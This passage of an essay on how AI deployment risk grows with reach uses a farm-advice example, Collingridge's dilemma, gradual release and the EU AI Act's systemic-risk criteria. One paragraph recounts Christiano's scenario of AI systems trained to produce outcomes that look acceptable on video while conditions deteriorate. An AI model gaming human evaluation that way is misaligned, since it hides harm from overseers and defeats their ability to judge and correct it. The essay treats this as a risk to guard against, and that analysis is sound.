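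Wider use raises both ρ and k. In the trial, one switch is worth at most $200 and the system advises 20 farmers before the first harvest, so ρk is $4,000. At full deployment, the thousandth farmer to switch loses $100 and costs each of the other 999 another 30 cents, for a total loss of nearly $400. The system also advises 1,000 farmers before the first harvest, so ρk is about $400,000. The actual loss is $100,000, because the early switches do some good. A situation can therefore be low-stakes in a trial and much less so at full deployment, even if the system and its advice stay the same.

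This bound holds even when errors are correlated, because ρk already allows for all k decisions being wrong in the same direction. But correlation undermines the common expectation that many small errors will mostly cancel out. Thresholds are a more serious problem. Suppose the only mill that processes the old crop closes when fewer than 300 farmers supply it. When the 701st farmer switches, the mill closes and no one can go back to the old crop. That decision has a very large ρ, although it looks exactly like the 700 before it.

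Retraining also depends on recognising a bad result. Christiano does not assume that people can measure every decision's true value, because the relevant facts may take years to appear. He warns that a world of small decisions could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing. In a discussion of his *What failure looks like* (2019), he imagined AI systems trained to produce outcomes that people would rate as acceptable on video. He thought the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. He was describing how failure would probably look if it came, but thought people would more likely avoid a catastrophe.

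### Gradual release and the difficulty of turning back

AI companies often argue that they can find problems by releasing systems gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this iterative deployment. The company argues that if AI improves in steps rather than one sudden leap, people can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI adds that it may limit a dangerous model to trusted users or closed settings. In Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research there, objected that the document leans towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

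In the crop example, a gradual release can reveal that the gain is shrinking before it disappears. Suppose the association extends the advice from 20 farmers to 200 in the second year, and the gain falls from $194 to $140, or 30 cents for each added farmer. If that trend continues, the gain will reach zero at about 667 farmers. The association can stop well before then if it compares the gain across stages. If it only checks that the gain is still positive, it will keep approving the next stage until more than 667 farmers have switched.

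Real data would be less clear. If weather changes the gain by $50 from year to year, the $54 drop could easily be chance. A smooth trend also can't be used to predict the mill's closure, because nothing changes at the mill until the 701st farmer leaves. And each stage has to last long enough for its effects to appear.

OpenAI's experience supports gradual release for a different kind of problem. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new long-running model internally saw failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. OpenAI takes this as support for iterative deployment. But limited internal use is a small trial, so the episode provides little evidence about effects that appear only when most people use a system.

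In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can't foresee a technology's harms while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time the harms are obvious, it has become hard to change. This problem is now known as Collingridge's dilemma. When only 20 farmers have switched, the association could easily limit the new crop but has no evidence that it should. By the time it has that evidence, all 1,000 have switched and the mill has closed.

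Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct later. The association could pay the mill to stay open for a few years, or keep 300 farmers on the old crop. The second option would also give the association a comparison group, though those farmers would sell in the same region and might be affected in other ways.

The dilemma can be escaped. Molina and Rowland foresaw the danger of CFCs, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, nine years after governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, partly because substitutes were available. Software can be even easier to withdraw. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o within days of a bad update. The changes people make around software, such as closing an agronomist's office, are much harder to reverse. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies.

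### What governments and researchers do about reach

The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts writes for governments, calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may already be widespread.

An international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 produced a list of research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The list describes research on AI's effects on society as greatly neglected and recommends field tests that begin small and expand gradually, as clinical trials do. It also makes society's ability to withstand failures and misuse a separate priority, because recent incidents showed that prevention was not enough.

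Even a large drug trial almost never treats everyone in a connected population, so an AI trial with the same design would still not observe Y(1, 1). Monitoring after release is therefore more important for AI systems that affect people through shared markets or institutions than for most drugs. A study cited in the Singapore list suggests that such monitoring can work. It found that talk of emotional dependence rose sharply in an online ChatGPT forum almost six months before journalists covered the issue.

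The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it defines partly by models' impact on the European market "due to their reach". The law presumes that a model has the capabilities required for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate other models, based partly on their number of users. The Act presumes a high market impact once a developer has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers of designated models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

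Counting users is a sensible way to anticipate rare failures and attacks. But the crop price depends on the share of growers who follow the advice, which a user count doesn't measure. Ten thousand businesses scattered across European industry may barely affect one another. The AI system in the crop example has 1,000 customers, a tenth of the Act's figure, but they are all the growers in the market.
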